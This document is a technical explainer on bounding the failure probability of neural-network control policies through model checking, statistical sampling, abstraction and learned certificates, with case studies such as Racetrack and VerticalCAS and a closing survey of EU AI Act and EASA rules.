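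In the other three comparisons the shortcut gave the right answer, but nothing in its output distinguishes those cases from Crazy Climber. The full calculation also takes longer. In a game of avoiding two obstacles, it increased the number of states from 625 to 15,625 and the time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes, for the same result of 0.84. An applicant could avoid the full calculation by shipping a system that always takes the most likely action, because the shortcut is the right check for such a system. The authority therefore has to know whether the system that enters service will choose its actions this way.

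### Where enumeration runs out of memory

Another of the 2022 tests shows how quickly the number of states grows. An agent moves around a square grid and has to avoid two moving obstacles. On a 10 × 10 grid, each of the three can be in any of 100 cells, which makes 100³, or one million, combinations. Gross and colleagues ran the test on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions in the chain | Time to build | Storm's calculation |
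|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 52 minutes | finished in 4 minutes |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 65 minutes | finished in 5 minutes |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 89 million | 110 minutes | failed |

The full MDP for the 10 × 10 grid, with 119 million transitions, was already too large for Storm. Following only the policy's actions therefore made two more grids feasible, but it didn't change how fast the model grows. More memory would make the 12 × 12 grid feasible, but a third obstacle would multiply the number of states by more than 100. This growth, known as the state explosion problem, affects any model that describes several independent things, such as aircraft, vehicles or organs.

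COOL-MC assumes that the network's decision depends only on the current state, so a policy with memory needs a larger model. If a sepsis policy also used the previous state, the model would need a state for each possible pair of previous and current states, up to about 514,000 instead of 717. The tool also needs a finite list of actions, so an analyst would have to round a continuous drug dose to a set of levels.

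### Simulating the policy instead

Deep statistical model checking, the method of Gros and colleagues, queries the network in the same way but doesn't store the chain. After each action, the program samples one next state from the model's probabilities. It continues until the run succeeds, fails or reaches a maximum length, then records the result and starts again. The estimated probability is the fraction of runs that met the requirement.

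The program needs to remember only the current state and a running count, so its memory use does not grow with the number of states. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) notes that sampling can easily handle models with billions of states. However, its estimates have statistical error. In the four-state example, about 860 of 1,000 simulated patients would survive, but chance alone could easily make it 840 or 880, so 1,000 runs can't show whether the policy meets a threshold of 0.85.

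Gros and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game. A car starts at rest on a grid and has to reach the goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the driver can independently raise or lower the car's horizontal and vertical speeds by one cell per step, or leave either unchanged, which gives nine actions. To simulate a slippery road, the model makes the chosen change fail with a set probability, and the car then keeps its old speed. A car travelling at three cells per step needs three successful braking actions to stop, so a bad decision can make a crash unavoidable several steps before it happens.

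They used three maps from earlier AI research, called Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and took 15 numbers as input: the car's position and speed, its distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of its distance to the goal. They trained the networks with deep Q-learning, in which a network practises the task and learns to predict the total reward each action will lead to. Reaching the goal added 100 points and crashing subtracted between 20 and 50, with later rewards counting for slightly less.

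Gros and colleagues chose these numbers because they made learning work, even though the numbers don't reflect how bad a crash is. With a higher crash penalty, the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with a lower one they learned to crash quickly. A high training score may mean only that the policy is good at collecting points, which is one reason to check the finished policy against a separate requirement.

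### What the Racetrack tests found

Gros and colleagues placed the car at rest in each cell of the map, estimated the probability of a crash or of reaching the goal, and coloured the cell by that estimate. They aimed for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, and each run could last up to 10,000 steps. For most tests the road was slippery 20% of the time, as in training.

The best network for Barto-small was fairly safe, with crash probabilities mostly below 0.1, but the risk was higher in the left turn before the goal. On Barto-big and Ring, even the best networks had crash probabilities above 0.5 over significant parts of the map. The risk generally increased with distance from the goal.

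In the stress test on Barto-big, where the road was slippery 50% of the time, the network's chance of reaching the goal matched the best achievable chance only near the goal line. Gros and colleagues computed the best achievable values by enumeration, using another model checker. Sampling policies could not have supplied these values, because the sample might always miss a better policy. For a model too large to enumerate, an authority may therefore be unable to tell whether a poor result is due to the network or to the difficulty of the task.

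Another test on Barto-big compared a network after 70,000 practice runs with the same network after 90,000. The average training score and the overall probability of reaching the goal both rose slightly, but in an area near the start, that probability fell below 0.25. An engineer who looked only at the training score would have kept the later network without noticing this drop.

On the Ring map, Gros and colleagues compared a network trained only from the starting line with one trained from random positions. The first happened to find a route to the goal along the bottom of the map and kept using it, so it never learned to drive in the top part. This would matter a great deal if the approval covered the whole map, though it might not if every car started on the line and stayed on the bottom route.

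*PyDSMC*, a later paper by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, supports the warning about training scores. It reports repeated tests of networks during training, on Racetrack and on a grid with moving obstacles. In both tasks, the network with the highest training score was substantially worse than the best network from the same training process. Training scores include the learner's exploratory actions and average over a network that is still changing, so they don't measure any one finished policy.

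To see how the method scales, Gros and colleagues divided each cell of Barto-big into smaller ones. The largest version had almost 150 million states, about 50 times as many as the grid on which COOL-MC failed. The number of runs needed for each starting cell hardly changed, but the time per cell grew roughly in proportion to the size of the map, because the car needed more steps to reach the goal. Covering every cell still took a lot of computation, and the scaling study used 158,377 hours of processing in total.

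The number of runs needed depended more on the quality of the network than on the size of the map. Poor networks crashed almost every time and good ones almost never did, so both needed relatively few runs. Networks that crashed about half the time needed the most. The usual approximation for the number of runs is 1.96² × p(1 − p)/0.01², where p is the true probability of a crash. This gives about 9,600 runs when p is 0.5 but only about 1,800 when p is 0.05.

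### How many runs are enough

An authority may prefer a number of runs that is sufficient whatever the true probability is. Let p be the true probability of failure, p̂ the fraction of N independent runs that fail, ε the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The derivation starts with Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average. Applied to the exponential of the error, it gives, for any positive number t,

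P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tNε) × (E[e^(t(X − p))])^N

where X is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it doesn't. For any quantity between 0 and 1, the expected value on the right is at most e^(t²/8), a result known as Hoeffding's lemma. The whole bound is then e^(−tNε + Nt²/8), which is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2Nε²). The same limit holds for an estimate that is too low. The chance of an error in either direction is therefore at most 2e^(−2Nε²), and requiring this to be no more than δ gives

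N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so N is at least 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula, which explains why the larger Racetrack maps needed hardly any more runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles the number of runs, but reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many.

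Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against this formula because it requires more runs than necessary. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact probability of each possible number of failures and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee.

Either method turns the estimate into an interval, which the analyst compares with the acceptance threshold, here 85% survival. If 86.2% of simulated patients survive, with an error of one percentage point, the interval runs from 85.2% to 87.2% and the policy passes. If 83% survive, it fails. If 85.7% survive, the interval includes the threshold, and the analyst can't decide without more runs.

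Many tools use intervals that are less reliable than their stated confidence level. A 95% interval should contain the true value in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever that value is. Common textbook formulas achieve this only on average, and they can do badly when the true probability is near 0 or 1, where most safety requirements lie. Budde and colleagues examined the default settings of current tools and found that, when the user fixes the number of runs, five of the eight tools that estimate probabilities this way use a sound method. When the tool applies a stopping rule instead, only two of ten do. Repeatedly checking whether the interval is narrow enough makes a tool more likely to stop when the results happen to look unusually consistent.

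In their most striking example, a 95% interval contains the true average only 39% of the time. The interval is calculated from 500 runs of a model whose average depends on a rare but very large outcome. If that outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, it has only a 39% chance of appearing at all in 500 runs, and the formula can't account for it when it doesn't appear.

The same thing can happen with safety results. For a network that never hit an obstacle, PyDSMC's default method gave a collision probability of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0, and counted the estimate as precise enough after 1,000 runs. The method calculates uncertainty from how much the results vary, so identical results give an interval of zero width. PyDSMC also offers sound methods, which an authority should insist on. PyDSMC's developers found in their experiments that one of these, Clopper-Pearson, needed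 about twice as many runs as the default.

The Racetrack results may rest on a method that has not been fully proved sound. The number of runs varied from cell to cell, so the tool evidently used a stopping rule. Budde and colleagues list a method by Chen as the default for this in earlier versions of the tool. Chen's method appears to work in practice, but nobody has proved it sound for probabilities close to 0.5. The 95% confidence also applies to each cell separately. Barto-big has 30 × 33 = 990 cells, including walls. To be 95% confident in the results for all of them at once, an analyst would divide δ by 990, which raises the required runs per cell from 18,445 to about 53,000.

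### One failure in a billion

An error of 0.01 is useless for a requirement of one failure in a billion, and reducing ε to one in a billion would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ runs. A better approach is to ask how many runs in a row must succeed. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. To rule out a failure probability of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05:

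N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If p is one in a billion, N is about three billion runs, all of which must succeed. If one fails, the analyst needs about 4.7 billion runs in total to support the same claim.

Three billion simulated runs may be feasible, although three billion real flights are not. In the Racetrack study, a query to the network took between 1 and 4 milliseconds. At 1 millisecond per query and one query per step, an encounter of 40 steps would take 0.04 seconds. Three billion encounters would then take about 33,000 hours of processing, around a fifth of what the Racetrack scaling study used. A detailed flight simulator would be far slower.

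If the limit is one failure per billion flight hours and dangerous encounters happen once per 1,000 hours, the policy can fail in at most one encounter in a million. Checking this by sampling takes only three million runs without a failure. At such low probabilities, though, gaps in the environment model are likely to be a bigger problem than the number of runs.

Rare-event methods are designed to estimate small probabilities with fewer runs. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose that, in the VerticalCAS model, a collision occurs if the pilot accelerates against a climb advisory for five seconds in a row at a critical moment. If the chance of this is 0.2 in each second, the collision has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. An analyst could raise the chance per second to 0.5, so that the collision happens in about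 one run in 32, and weight each collision by (0.2/0.5)⁵, or about 0.01. The estimate is still correct on average, but getting its error down to 10% of the true value takes about 12,000 runs instead of 1.2 million.

The saving depends on knowing how the system fails. Suppose a fault in the network causes a collision only when the pilot obeys it for all 40 seconds. In the original model, the probability of this collision is 0.8⁴⁰, about one in 7,500, so 30,000 ordinary runs would have a 98% chance of finding it. In the altered simulation, the probability is 0.5⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion, so the analyst would almost certainly never see it. The estimate would look precise but be much too low. This is a particular danger with neural policies, because the analyst is looking for mistakes that nobody expects.

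Importance splitting leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The analyst divides the path to failure into stages, such as ever smaller distances between two aircraft, and when a run reaches a new stage, starts many copies of it from that point. If there are nine stages and a run has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each, the probability of failure is one in a billion, but the simulation only has to estimate probabilities of about 0.1. This works well when danger builds up gradually. It helps less when failure starts with a wrong advisory in a small region of states, because runs in which the aircraft are close together are not necessarily near that region.

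Guarantees are also harder to obtain, because the sound methods for averages need an upper limit on what a single run can contribute. In the importance sampling example, a failed run in which the pilot always obeyed would count as (0.8/0.5)⁴⁰, or about 150 million failures, and a limit that high makes the interval too wide to be useful. An authority could reasonably accept a rare-event estimate as support for a claim about a known hazard, such as pilot error, alongside many ordinary runs to look for unknown hazards.

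### What the applicant has to hand over

Neither enumeration nor sampling requires a network's weights, which applicants may not want to reveal because they can be valuable trade secrets. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes other methods that do need the weights, such as predicate abstraction. The original Racetrack program loaded the weights only because its developers found it easier to rebuild the network inside their own software than to connect the two.

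| Method | Access to the network | Description of the environment | What the authority can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration (COOL-MC) | Queries | MDP small enough to store the chain | The probability in the model, for every state in the chain |
| Sampling from a formal model (deep statistical model checking) | Queries | MDP of any size that a program can run | The probability in the model, within a stated error and confidence, for the chosen starting state |
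| Sampling from a simulator (PyDSMC) | Queries | Any simulator with a standard interface | The same, but for the simulator |

Enumeration therefore supports the strongest claim, apart from numerical errors in the solver. It can also need far fewer queries. The sepsis model needs only 717, whereas simulating 18,445 stays of about ten steps each would take more than 180,000 unless the program stored and reused the answers.

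PyDSMC requires the least from the applicant, since many AI developers already have a simulator and few have a formal model. But an authority can read a formal model such as an MDP, question its probabilities and use it to compute the best achievable result. If the applicant provides a simulator instead, the authority may have only a program to run, which makes it harder to find out what the simulation leaves out.

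With query access, the authority also has to know that the network answering its queries is the one that will enter service. The applicant could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights do, and an inspector could later compare it with the installed software. Repeating part of the test is another useful check. Gros and colleagues published their program, training scripts, final weights and log files for the original Racetrack experiments, so anyone can rerun a few cells.

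Even a complete enumeration checks the network only at the inputs the model contains. In the sepsis model, the network receives only the average values of 47 measurements for each group of patients. A real patient's blood pressure and laboratory results will almost never match those averages exactly. The figure of 0.8751 therefore doesn't rule out that the network would choose a worse treatment for a patient whose values differ slightly from the averages.

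## Bounding the failure probability when inputs are continuous

The sepsis model has only 717 states because its builders sorted patients into groups. A real patient's blood pressure can take any value in a range, as can an aircraft's altitude, so the possible inputs can't all be listed. Even if an analyst rounded altitudes to the nearest foot and vertical speeds to the nearest foot per second, VerticalCAS would have more than 200 billion states. The result would also hold only at the rounded points, because the network might give a different advisory between them.

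An abstraction makes the problem finite again by using a model in which each state stands for a region of real states. Where the real states in a region could behave differently, the analyst assumes the worst. The resulting bound is sound, meaning that the true probability of failure within the environment model can't be higher, although it may be much lower.

### From points to cells

Bacci and Parker published a method of this kind for neural policies in 2020, and Katz and colleagues published another in 2021. The 2021 method is easier to follow because it divides the whole input space into a fixed set of boxes, called cells. It runs a network verifier on each cell c to find a set A_c that contains every action the network could choose anywhere in that cell.

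The next step is the same backward calculation as for the sepsis patient, with cells in place of states. Let P(c) be the bound on the probability of failure from cell c. Cells that overlap the failure region get the value 1. For every other cell,

P(c) = max over a in A_c of Σ_c′ T(c′ | c, a) × P(c′)

The maximum means that if the network could choose several actions somewhere in the cell, the calculation uses the most dangerous one. The transition probabilities T need a similar adjustment. Suppose an action has several possible outcomes, such as the nine combinations of accelerations in VerticalCAS, and outcome i has probability pᵢ. Starting from different points in c, the same outcome can lead to several cells, which form the set C′ᵢ. Katz and colleagues assign all of pᵢ to the worst of them:

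T(c′ | c, a) = Σᵢ pᵢ, counting only the outcomes i for which c′ is the cell in C′ᵢ with the highest P

Suppose the network might choose either "climb" or "do not descend" in some cell. After "climb", one outcome has probability 0.8 and can lead to a cell with a bound of 0.01 or one with a bound of 0.03. The other outcome has probability 0.2 and can lead to a cell with a bound of 0.10 or one with a bound of 0.20. The bound for "climb" is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.064. If the same calculation gives 0.10 for "do not descend", the cell's bound is 0.10, even if the network chooses that advisory in only one corner of the cell.

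The bound is sound because every real aircraft in the cell takes one of the actions in A_c, and each outcome moves it to one of the cells in C′ᵢ. The calculation never uses a lower value than the one that applies to that aircraft.

### Why large cells are useless

Assuming the worst at every step can make the bound meaningless. For example, a drone might start 20 metres from a wall. Each second it moves one metre away with probability 0.6, and a gust pushes it one metre closer with probability 0.4. The probability that it ever hits the wall is about 0.0003.

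Suppose we now divide the distance into cells two metres wide. A drone in the cell from 4 to 6 metres may move away from the wall and still be in the same cell, for example by going from 4 metres to 5. A drone that moves closer may enter the next cell. If we assume the worst case at each step, the drone stays in its cell with probability 0.6, moves one cell closer with probability 0.4 and never moves to a cell farther away. It is then certain to hit the wall eventually, so the bound is 1.

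Smaller cells reduce this error, but the number of cells grows quickly. Katz and colleagues therefore begin with one cell that covers the whole input space and split only cells in which the network could choose more than one action, down to a minimum size. To save time, they first evaluate the network at the cell's corners. If the corners give different actions, they split the cell without running the verifier and use the pattern of disagreement to choose which inputs to split. For VerticalCAS this took about 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours if every cell were the minimum size.

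They split more cells during the probability calculation, using two further tests. One finds cells from which a single outcome could lead to places with very different bounds, which was the problem with the drone. The other finds cells in which the possible actions have very different bounds. Large cells do no harm where two aircraft are far apart and every nearby bound is low.

### The VerticalCAS study

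VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each has five hidden layers of 25 units, takes the other four state variables as input and outputs a score for each of the nine advisories. The failure is again a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically).

Katz and colleagues first tried a reduced problem in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. They chose a high speed because early experiments had given the loosest bounds there. The bounds below are the highest for any cell with 40 seconds left:

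| Which cells they split | Number of cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with more than one possible advisory | 340,000 | 157 seconds | 1.0 |
| Also those where one outcome leads to bounds more than 0.5 apart | 690,000 | 218 seconds | 1.0 |
| The same, with a limit of 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 0.372 |
| The same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 0.0305 |
| Also those where the possible advisories' bounds are more than 0.005 apart | 12 million | 106 minutes | 0.0268 |

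The networks and the environment model are the same in every row, so the fall from 1.0 to 0.0268 comes entirely from using smaller cells. Almost all of the fall comes from splitting cells whose successors differ. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells.

For the full problem, the highest bound on the failure probability with 40 seconds left was 0.0605. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The highest bound came from an unusual cell in which both aircraft are descending steeply and the pilot's own aircraft, about 660 feet above the intruder, is closing on it at roughly 22 feet per second. When both aircraft start in level flight, the bound was 0.0473.

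To see how loose these bounds were, Katz and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each starting point they tested and also calculated the collision probability for the table of numbers that the networks replace. All three methods showed high risk in much the same places. The bounds were never lower than the other two estimates and stayed close to them. With 1,000 simulations, an estimate near 0.05 has a margin of error of about 0.013, so the comparison can't detect small differences, but it shows that the abstraction no longer exaggerates the risk much.

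A bound of 0.0605 is still far too high for approval. It is about 60,000 times the limit if a requirement of one failure per billion flight hours means one per million encounters, as in the earlier example. More computing time might lower the bound somewhat. But the table of numbers scores almost as badly as the networks in the same model, so most of the remaining risk probably comes from the assumption that pilots accelerate against the advisory 20% of the time. An authority would have to settle that assumption before it could learn much more about the networks.

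The ten days do produce a bound that covers every altitude and speed in the modelled range, including those nobody thought to test, whereas a set of simulations covers only one starting point. The work also revealed a design error in how the policy had been generated.

### Following boxes forward from the start

Bacci and Parker's 2020 method, MOSAIC, begins with a box that contains the permitted starting states and works forward, without a fixed grid. The abstraction therefore includes only regions that the system might reach.

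For each box, the program determines where the network selects each action. It adds an extra output to the network that is negative wherever the network selects a given action and positive everywhere else, then calculates upper and lower bounds on that output over the box. The network always selects the action in the box if both bounds are negative, and never does if both are positive. Otherwise, the program cuts the box in half and repeats the calculation on each half. For each resulting piece, it calculates a new box that contains every state the system could move to next.

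The new boxes become the states of an MDP. Its "actions" represent the pieces of each box, since the system could be in any of them. The model checker PRISM then finds the highest probability of failure over all these possibilities. In the experiments, the only randomness comes from faulty equipment, which carries out the policy's action twice with probability 0.2.

MOSAIC places each new box wherever the system goes, so it avoids the drone's problem of always landing in the worst cell of a fixed grid. However, the boxes multiply at every step, and each is slightly larger than it needs to be. Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard exercises, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart, and got as far as seven steps. The pendulum needed up to 225,000 abstract states and about 50 minutes. For part of the starting region, they proved that failure within seven steps was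 impossible, but the networks had trained on runs of up to 1,000 steps.

In 2022, Bacci and Parker extended the approach to policies that choose actions at random, using the interval models described earlier. If a policy pushes left with probability 0.9 at one corner of a region and 0.6 at another, the transition for that region gets the interval from 0.6 to 0.9. They used an exact optimisation method to calculate the highest and lowest scores the network can give each action in the region, then converted these scores into probability limits. If the interval was too wide, they split the region.

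They also tried regions with slanted sides, such as octagons, which can fit the reachable states more closely than rectangles. The bounds depended heavily on these settings:

| Task | Steps | Highest bound | Lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing, from a wide range of starts | 20 | 0.63, in 30 minutes | 0, in 33 minutes |
| Following another car without passing it | 7 | 0.62, in 29 minutes | 0.031, in 152 minutes |
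| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | 0.057, in 71 minutes | 0.057, in 69 minutes |

For the ball, the analysis with rectangles gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the failure probability, but the analysis with octagons proved that the same policy could not fail within 20 steps. A high upper bound is therefore not evidence that a policy is dangerous. To reject a policy, an authority would need other evidence, such as simulated runs that fail. A low upper bound would be enough to accept a policy, provided the authority also accepted the environment model.

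Progress since then is hard to quantify. Marzari and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that verification over many steps has no standard benchmarks, and that growth in the number of states is still the main obstacle. Newer network verifiers are faster, but the step they speed up can be a small part of the calculation. In the VerticalCAS study, that step, the initial division into cells, took 11 minutes out of ten days.

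Researchers have also made interval models easier to build for systems with disturbances that can take any value, such as wind. Katz and colleagues allowed only a fixed number of outcomes for each action. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes two ways to construct the intervals for a continuous system. The first uses sampled runs, and its guarantee holds with a stated probability. The second uses a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next. This method can include transitions that never happen, so some intervals start at zero, which the 2022 method did not allow.

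### Replacing the grid with a function

Abate (2025) writes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that the best algorithms for building a finite abstraction either slowly produce a small model or quickly produce a large one that requires a lot of computation to check. The alternative is a certificate, a function whose existence proves the bound without a finite model.

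For a limit on the probability of failure, the certificate is a function V that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every failure state.
- From any other state, the average value of V one step later is no higher than its value now.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. If V meets these conditions, the probability of ever failing from state s is at most V(s).

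To prove this, suppose we start many runs from s and stop each run if it fails. The average of V over all the runs begins at V(s) and never rises. If a fraction q of the runs have failed after some number of steps, those runs contribute at least q × 1 to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So q is at most V(s), however many steps have passed.

In the four-state sepsis example, let V be 0.2 at the start, 0.25 in the middle state, 1 at death and 0 at survival. From the middle state, the average V one step later is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is below 0.25. From the start, under a0, the average is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, which is below 0.2. The probability of death from the start is therefore at most 0.2. The true probability is 0.14, so this certificate is a little loose, but checking it takes only two multiplications.

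The advantage is larger when the states are continuous. For the drone at a distance of x metres, let V(x) = (2/3)ˣ. One second later, the average is

0.6 × (2/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (2/3)ˣ × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)ˣ

so it never rises, and V is at least 1 once the drone reaches the wall. This one formula covers every distance, has no time limit and gives a bound of 0.0003 at 20 metres, where the two-metre cells gave 1.

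Nobody could guess such a formula for a typical neural policy, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the leading method, which alternates between two programs. A learner adjusts the second network until it meets the conditions at a set of sample states. A verifier then searches all the states for one where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and tries again. If the verifier proves there are none, the certificate is valid.

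The verifier often needs a grid again. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) checks the conditions at a finite set of points and uses a limit on how fast the functions can change to extend the results to the points in between. If a condition holds at a point with 0.05 to spare, and the quantities in it can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, the condition holds everywhere within 0.005 of that point. With points 0.01 apart and four inputs that each range from 0 to 1, that takes about 100 million points. Still, each check covers a single step, so errors don't build up over time as they did with the drone's cells.

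Work from 2025 and 2026 extends certificates in several directions:

- *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) deals with systems that change continuously in time, and trains a policy and its certificate together. Its certificates prove that the system reaches a goal without passing through an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β. A requirement of 0.999 would need β to be 1,000.
- Rickard, Abate and Margellos, in *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025), leave out the exhaustive search. They train the certificate on recorded runs and calculate how likely it is to be valid for a new one. This avoids the most expensive step, but the result is a statistical guarantee, like those from sampling.
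- Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, connect certificates with ordinary training. Many learning methods already estimate a value function, which is the total future reward to expect from each state. With a suitable choice of reward, subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate.

The last result might eventually make certificates a by-product of training. So far, it applies only to properties that hold with probability 1, which means it could not prove that the probability of a collision is below 0.001. Abate and colleagues tested it on a small grid world with finitely many states. Abate says the field still needs faster solvers, certificates for more kinds of requirement and well-maintained software.

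If those arrive, certificates would suit approval well, because the applicant would do the difficult search and the authority would only have to repeat the final check, using its own verifier if it wished.

### When the input is an image

All these methods depend on the system having few inputs. Halving the range of each of VerticalCAS's four inputs produces 16 cells, but doing the same for each pixel of a 100 × 100 black-and-white photograph produces 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Katz and colleagues say that their method will not scale to images.

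Smaller numbers wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an environment model describes positions and speeds, not pixels. To connect the two, someone would have to specify every image a camera might produce, in any weather and light, when an aircraft is, for example, two metres left of a runway's centre line.

Researchers usually avoid this by replacing the camera and its network with a table of measured error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did so in a 2023 case study of TaxiNet, a network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway by estimating its distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose to that line from a camera image. They divided the distances and angles into a few classes and used test images to count how often the network confused one class with another. If the network classified 5% of the "left" images as "centre", the model would give that error a probability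 of 0.05. The resulting model is finite and small enough for an ordinary probabilistic model checker.

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses error rates to design the controller, the part of the system that acts on the network's output. The method, DeepDECS, first applies quick checks to each input, such as whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8 and whether a small change to the input would alter its answer. It then measures the error rate separately for inputs that pass all, some or none of the checks. The network is more accurate on inputs that pass more checks, so the controller can act on those predictions and be cautious with the rest.

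In their main example, a robot crosses a warehouse and has to finish without a collision with probability at least 0.9. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is about to collide with another vehicle, and the controller decides whether to go on or wait. The program searches for controllers that meet the requirement in the model. (This network's inputs are distances, speeds and angles, but DeepDECS uses only its error rates, so the same steps would work for a camera.)

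A bound computed from cells holds for every input, even the worst point in the worst cell. Using an error rate instead gives up that guarantee, because the rate describes the average test image and the network may fail on an image that the test set doesn't contain. Calinescu and colleagues require a test set that represents the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is approved to operate. If the test images come from dry days and the aircraft taxis in the rain, the calculated probability no longer applies.

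An average detection rate can mislead even when the test set is good. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that must brake for an obstacle. The chance of detecting the obstacle in any one image is 0.27 at 45 metres, 0.5 at 35 metres and 0.73 at 25 metres. If the model treats everything from 25 to 45 metres as one state, the average is about 0.5, which is much too optimistic for a car at 45 metres.

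Cleaveland and colleagues correct for this in two steps. They first replace each measured rate with a confidence interval, at a level strict enough for all the intervals to hold at once. They then widen each interval by how much detection appears to change within the state, which they estimate by fitting a smooth curve to all the data. The result is an interval MDP. For a car that started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the calculated range contained the true safety probability for every state size they tried. Without the widening, it did so only when the states were very small.

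This restores part of the guarantee. With high probability over the choice of test data, the true probability lies within the calculated range. This depends on the fitted curve capturing how much detection really varies, which mostly held in their experiments, but they have not proved it in general.

Their calculation also assumes that detection in each image is independent of detection in the others, with a probability that depends only on the car's position and speed. The VerticalCAS analysis makes the same independence assumption about pilots. The assumption fails for a camera in fog, which can hide an obstacle for a whole approach. An error rate measured on separate images can't show that misses occur together, so an authority would also need recordings of whole approaches.

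## What regulators currently ask for and accept

No authority is known to have approved a neural policy based on a probability from model checking. As of December 2026, no aviation rule in force requires such a calculation. An applicant could still propose one as a means of compliance, and its acceptance would depend mostly on how the network was trained and how much harm a wrong action could do.

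### Europe's proposed rules

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, human oversight and robustness. These requirements affect aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. The European Commission must now take them into account when it adopts aviation rules, prepared by EASA, on AI safety components.

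Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A PCTL property with an acceptance threshold, verified by probabilistic model checking, fits that description. So does a target of 99% correct answers on a test set, because the Act does not specify what the probability should measure or how low the risk should be.

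EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to that part of the Act. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, engineers at Airbus Defence and Space) explains that EASA planned to start with soft law of this kind instead of binding regulation.

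EASA classifies AI systems partly by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The last column below applies them to collision avoidance, as an illustration:

| Level | Role of the AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision | Tidying up radar data for later analysis |
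| 1 | Supports a person's decision | Advising the pilot to climb |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Starting the climb while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Steering a drone that nobody is watching |

EASA's proposal covers Level 1 (assistance) and Level 2 (human-AI teaming), according to the aviation news service AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). A network that issues advisories like those of VerticalCAS would be at Level 1, because the pilot decides whether to follow them. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, says EASA expects no approvals above Level 1 before 2035.

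The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for later. The consultation lasted three months. When EASA announced the proposal, it promised a second one in 2026 to apply the general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). EASA's September conference paper lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work, but not a second proposal or a final version of the first. That same month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving toward domain-specific requirements. The wider phase of work that includes this rulemaking runs until 2027, according to slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia (*EASA Artificial Intelligence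 (AI) Roadmap*).

Since 2021, EASA has published concept papers describing what it expects to ask of applicants. The first two issues dealt mainly with supervised learning. In June 2026, it released a proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, and invited comments until 12 August. This draft is the closest thing to official European guidance on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

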